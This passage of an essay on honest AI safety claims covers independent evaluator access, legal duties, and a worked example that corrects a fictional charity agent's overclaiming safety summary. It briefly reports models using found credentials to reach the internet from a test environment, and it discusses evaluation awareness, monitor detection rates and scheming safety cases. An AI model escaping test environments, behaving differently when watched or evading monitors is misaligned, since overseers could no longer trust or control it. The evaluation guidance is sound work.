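Readers of a published report can check the summary against the results chapter, but only someone with access can check it against the test logs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

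This is a large change from METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen only the company's internal report, expect future work to have different terms. METR's agreement for the four security incidents covers transcripts from outside the period when they occurred and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree.

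Doubts remain even when outside evaluators have access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about both the state of the science and the independence of the field. An evaluator without equity in a developer may still want to be invited back, and the developer decides whom to invite. The fourth incident is still a good argument for outside review, because Anthropic's staff found it while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had reviewed them.

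### Legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident, so it would not cover an overclaim about leaked donor records.

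US consumer law covers more ordinary claims. The Federal Trade Commission expects sellers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they make it. A seller who advertises that "tests prove" something must have at least the level of evidence those words imply. A company that sold the donor agent with the words "tests prove it never leaks" would struggle to meet that standard even with 10,000 clean tests, because no number of tests can prove that the agent never leaks.

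Investors have some protection against unsupported opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a document offering shares can mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. By similar reasoning, "we believe the risk is low" might mislead investors if nobody had investigated the risk.

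These duties could also encourage vagueness. A court can test "fewer than 4 in 10,000" against the records, but "low" is hard to prove false, so a cautious lawyer may prefer it. An exemption for good faith has the opposite effect, because a label written at the time records what the author knew and relied on.

### Secrecy, cost and the price of candor

Developers have sound reasons to withhold some evidence. Anthropic removes parts of its public safety roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid informing attackers about its defenses, though all full-time employees and the board can read the complete version. When it described its models' unintended actions in October, Anthropic did not name the affected organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

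Secrecy can justify leaving out a detail, but not making the claim stronger. An author who can't describe an attack can still write "failed search, six campaigns, methods withheld". In their comparison, Reed and colleagues gave credit for details that a developer withheld as sensitive if a third party vouched for them. The hardest case is a monitor's detection rate, because a precise figure may help attackers or a future model evade the monitor. Even so, Anthropic publicly reported that its monitor had flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions.

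Positive controls and repeated elicitation take skilled staff and computing time, often just before a release, so developers can fairly object to the effort. That objection is weak for gaps that take little work to close. Reed and colleagues note that developers could fill some of these by summarizing a few facts from the paper that introduced the benchmark. A developer short of time can also make a narrower claim, which needs no extra testing.

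The most troubling objection is that companies may be punished for candor. The day after Anthropic disclosed its three incidents, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company's models "broke out" of a test environment. Anthropic had written that the models used an open path and did not deliberately try to escape. One article is weak evidence of punishment, and the phrase was fairly accurate for Mythos 5, which reached the internet with credentials it had found during the exercise. But the two affected organizations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins, so the company might have avoided the coverage by not searching for incidents.

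A reader who ranks developers by the number of incidents they disclose will tend to rank the developer that searches most diligently as the most dangerous. Regulators and journalists can reduce this bias by asking every developer how many transcripts it searched and what share of planted incidents the search found.

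## A worked example: labeling and reviewing one report

Before the donor agent goes into service, the charity's project manager writes a safety summary for the trustees. Like the charity, the summary is fictional, and each of its five sentences contains an overclaim:

> Extensive testing, including attacks by outside security experts, shows that the agent discloses confidential data in less than 0.03% of emails. The experts also confirmed that outsiders cannot trick it. It never handles donors' payment details, because a formally verified database rule blocks its access to them. An internal alarm shows with 97% accuracy that the agent knows when it is disclosing data. The agent is therefore safe for all our work with donors.

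The first four sentences draw on the 10,000 test tasks, the six attack campaigns, the database rule and the alarm that monitors the agent's activations. The fifth is the overall conclusion.

### The label table

To correct the summary, the manager goes back to the records and fills in a label for each of the first four claims.

| Field | Ordinary requests | Attacks by outsiders | Payment fields | Alarm |
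|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claim | The agent discloses confidential data in fewer than 4 of every 10,000 drafts | The agent probably has no leak as easy to find as the one staff planted | The agent's account cannot read the payment fields | A staged disclosure gets a higher alarm score than a clean draft about 97% of the time |
| Form of claim | Rate | Absence of one kind of leak | Absence, within stated assumptions | Rate |
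| Kind of evidence | Sampling | Failed search | Constructive guarantee | Sampling, of an association |
| Extent | 10,000 tasks, none flagged; checker caught 40 of 50 planted disclosures | Six three-day campaigns; 4 of 5 control campaigns found the planted leak | Every permission on December 1; the program found 5 of 5 planted errors | 50 staged disclosures and 500 clean drafts; 95% interval 0.91 to 0.99 |
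| Scope | Launch version; individual emails that staff request | Launch version; attackers who can send requests and read drafts | The agent's own account; not attachments, notes or messages | Launch version; disclosures that staff asked for |
| Linking assumption | Future requests resemble past ones; the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work | Attackers are no better than the teams; the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work | The database enforces its permissions; the agent has no other account | Real disclosures resemble staged ones inside the model |
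| Confidence | Moderate: effect of evaluation awareness not measured | Moderate: only five control campaigns | High for the permissions, moderate for the second assumption: password search never tested | Low for real disclosures: none in the trial |
| What would overturn it | Three or more disclosures in the first 1,000 drafts | A similar leak that somebody finds and staff reproduce | Any record of the account reading a payment field | A score well below 0.91 in a fresh trial |

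In the first label drafted for the agent, the claimed disclosure rate was 3 in 10,000, and two disclosures in 1,000 drafts would have overturned the label. At a rate of 4 in 10,000, two or more disclosures would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and three or more less than 1% of the time, so the manager set the threshold at three.

The manager also limited the first claim to individual emails, because only ten of the test tasks were mass mailings. A useful way to record such gaps, from Reynolds (2026), *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, is to mark each step of an argument as supported, defeated or unresolved. In an invented example, a law firm tests an AI research assistant on 200 requests of each type, and lawyers correct its memos. The firm will accept the assistant for a type of request if the 95% upper bound on the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and no memo cites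 a source that nobody can find.

For questions about termination clauses, 1 of 200 final memos was defective and the bound was 2.35%, so the claim was supported. When testers added irrelevant cases to the search results, 2 of 200 were defective and the bound was 3.11%, which left the claim unresolved. For questions about notice periods, 18 of 200 were defective, which defeated the claim. The firm could not settle the unresolved claim by pooling the memos from searches with irrelevant cases with the first set, because the claim was only about those searches. By the same reasoning, the agent's safety on mass mailings is unresolved, and averaging them with 9,990 individual emails would hide this.

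### What the summary should have claimed

The manager's second version reads:

> We ran the agent on 10,000 randomly chosen past staff requests, and our checker flagged no disclosures. If the checker catches 80% of disclosures, as it did in a trial, the agent discloses confidential data in fewer than 4 of every 10,000 individual emails (95% confidence). We have almost no evidence about mass mailings. Six teams spent three days each trying to trick the agent and found no disclosures. Four of five similar teams found a leak we had planted. On December 1, the agent's account had no permission to read the payment fields, but the agent can still read payment details in attachments and notes. An experimental alarm can usually distinguish disclosures we staged from clean drafts, but we do not know whether it would catch real ones. We recommend using the agent for individual emails for six months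 and having staff write mass mailings themselves. This recommendation assumes that future requests will resemble past ones (judgment), that the agent behaves at work as it did in our tests (judgment), and that it poses no other serious danger (judgment).

Some of the three judgments are better supported than others. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), a proposal for red teams that advise company boards, has grades for this difference. An assumption is "inferred" if it comes from similar evidence or expert judgment that nobody has tested directly, "asserted" if it has too little support to base a decision on, and "unknown" if the evidence is unavailable. The proposal says the board should treat an "unknown" as a finding in itself.

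The first judgment is inferred from the manager's years of handling donor requests. The second is unknown because nobody has measured how the agent behaves when it recognizes a test. The third is only asserted until staff list the other ways the agent could do harm. They could probably do that in an afternoon, so the trustees should ask for the list before they vote.

The trustees also have to decide whether the risk is tolerable. If the agent writes 25,000 emails in six months, a rate of 4 in 10,000 would mean ten disclosures. Reynolds has the law firm compare its options, which range from no assistant to drafting with a light check. To make that comparison, the charity would need to know how often volunteers send confidential data to the wrong person, which it has never counted.

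### A reviewer's six steps

Suppose a trustee has received the original summary and asked for the label table and test records. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people that took about four person-months in total. The trustee has only one evening, so she starts with the claim that matters most. When she writes comments, she follows SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018), an earlier edition of the standard for GSN diagrams. It recommends naming the specific problem, such as "lack of coverage", because an author can do little with "insufficient argument".

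To find the claim her approval depends on most, the trustee crosses out one sentence at a time and asks whether she would still approve the agent. She would still approve it without the claim about the alarm. Without the disclosure rate, she would know almost nothing about the agent's ordinary work, so her approval depends most on that claim. She then supposes that all four claims are true and looks for ways the agent could still do harm. It could delete a donor's record, or write to a widow as if her husband were alive. The defect is that all four claims concern disclosure, while "safe" covers much more.

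The trustee checks the kind of evidence behind the disclosure rate by asking who chose the test cases. Staff drew 10,000 cases at random, but the security experts chose theirs to provoke failures. The first sentence therefore cites the experts' attacks to support a rate that those attacks cannot measure.

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found a more serious mismatch. The company relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence. The reviewers found neither, only a short analogy with human employees, so the premise should have carried the label "judgment". They also found counterexamples, including a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without anyone needing to hide anything.

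The trustee looks for a *positive control*, a test of whether the checker would have noticed a disclosure. The checker missed ten of the 50 disclosures that staff planted, but the summary's 0.03% bound holds only if it misses none. She also reads the ten misses to see whether they have anything in common. If the checker had caught only two of ten hints about anonymous donors, for example, the bound for such hints would be about 0.15%.

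To test the linking assumption, the trustee compares the test that produced the disclosure rate with the use it is supposed to predict, using Reynolds's five points: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

| Point | In the tests | Next year | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Launch version | Whatever version the supplier provides | Only if the charity can fix the version |
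| Population | Past requests, 0.1% of them mass mailings | A fundraising plan with a mass mailing every month | No |
| Conditions | A copy of the donor records | Live records | Probably |
| Outcome | Disclosures that the checker flagged | All disclosures | After correcting for misses |
| Period | The weeks before launch | Twelve months | Unknown |

The defect is in the second row. "All our work with donors" includes a monthly mass mailing, which the tests barely covered.

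*What two claims share.* SCSC warns that two pieces of evidence may be less convincing together than they seem if both start from the same flawed model. The tests and the attacks both assume that the agent behaves normally when tested. The trustee finds a less obvious connection in the contractor's notes. The 500 "clean" drafts in the alarm's trial came from the 10,000 test tasks, and the contractor considered them clean because the checker had flagged nothing. Any draft with a disclosure the checker missed may therefore have counted as clean when the contractor built and scored the alarm. The defect is that the summary presents the alarm as separate evidence, although the alarm may share the checker's blind spots.

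The same question matters if the trustees want staff to read every email before it goes out, since staff may miss the same disclosures as the checker. Reynolds recommends measuring the result of the whole process instead of combining separate detection rates.

The trustee compares the summary's verbs with the table, underlining "shows", "confirmed", "cannot", "never handles", "knows" and "is". The table supports "cannot" only for the account's access to the payment fields. She notes "never handles" as the defect, because the agent handles payment details whenever it opens a scanned bank form. Reynolds describes a similar real case, in which companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to tools from two of the companies.

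### When each label expires

The trustees approve the second version, and the agent starts work. From then on, staff need to know which events invalidate which labels.

| Event | Ordinary requests | Attacks by outsiders | Payment fields | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Expires; test a fresh sample | Expires; repeat the campaigns | Remains valid if the agent uses the same account | Expires; rebuild and retest |
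| New tool | Expires until staff test the agent with the tool | Expires; the tool may give attackers a new route | Suspended until staff check which account the tool uses | Expires until staff retest it with the tool |
| One reported disclosure | Usually remains valid; count the others | Expires if an outsider could have caused it | Remains valid unless the data came from a payment field | Check whether the alarm went off |
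| Six months without further testing | Still describes the launch tests, but is a weaker forecast | Expires | Remains valid if nothing has changed; repeat the check | Use suspended until a fresh trial |

The charity may not notice a model update. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer online access to their models. All nine had dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general model name currently referred to. DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten documented releases over 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the same model as in the published safety tests.

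The charity should therefore request a fixed version where it can, and write the exact name in the label's scope. It should also test the model through the service it will use. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model may behave differently on each.

To detect changes that nobody announces, staff can rerun a fixed set of requests every week. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change:

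*D* = the probability that a request has a different outcome under the new version

An outcome here means a type of action, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If 25 of 500 fixed requests now have a different outcome, *D* is about 5%, and staff should read those 25. The change may be an improvement. *D* would not increase if the agent still wrote the email but now added a stranger's address, so staff also need to run the checker on the new drafts. *RADE* also recommends a fresh set of unfamiliar requests.

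Staff should not assume that a newer model is safer. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) studied the gap between how well AI-written code works and how secure it is. When models had 50 attempts at each task, the gap widened in the middle generation of three model families and then narrowed. Someone who compared only the oldest and newest versions would have missed the widening.

A new tool can change the agent's behavior even if the model stays the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the complete configuration that people will use, including its memory, tool rules and workflows. Suppose staff add a tool that logs in with the accountant's password to export donor lists to a spreadsheet. The agent's own account still cannot read the payment fields, so the database check would pass again. But the agent can now get the card numbers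 through the tool, so the assumption that it has no other account is no longer true.

A single reported disclosure is consistent with the claimed rate. At 4 in 10,000, there is about an 80% chance of at least one disclosure in the first month's 4,200 emails. One complaint also doesn't show that the rate is 1 in 4,200, because most people who receive someone else's data may never report it. Staff should run the checker on every email sent so far and compare the count with the limit in the label. If they then change the agent's instructions to prevent a repeat, the label for ordinary requests expires because the agent is a new version.

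The disclosure may be more damaging to the claim about outsiders. If an attacker could have triggered the leak during the campaigns, six teams missed it, which implies at 95% confidence that such a team has at most a 39% chance of finding a leak of that kind. Staff should add the leak to their positive controls before hiring anyone to search again.

After six months without further testing, the claim about outsiders reaches its expiry date, which staff set because attackers' methods improve. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case raised the related problem that developers deliberately improve some of the abilities the case says a model lacks. They wanted the case to explain what observed behavior would invalidate it.

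Reynolds argues that a change reopens only the steps it affects, so the charity can reuse its task definitions, scoring rules and planted leaks when it renews the labels. Staff can repeat the permission check in minutes. They can also run the checker on the 25,000 emails the agent has written since launch. If the checker flagged none and still caught 80% of disclosures, the upper bound would fall from almost 4 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000, and would be based on real work instead of tests.
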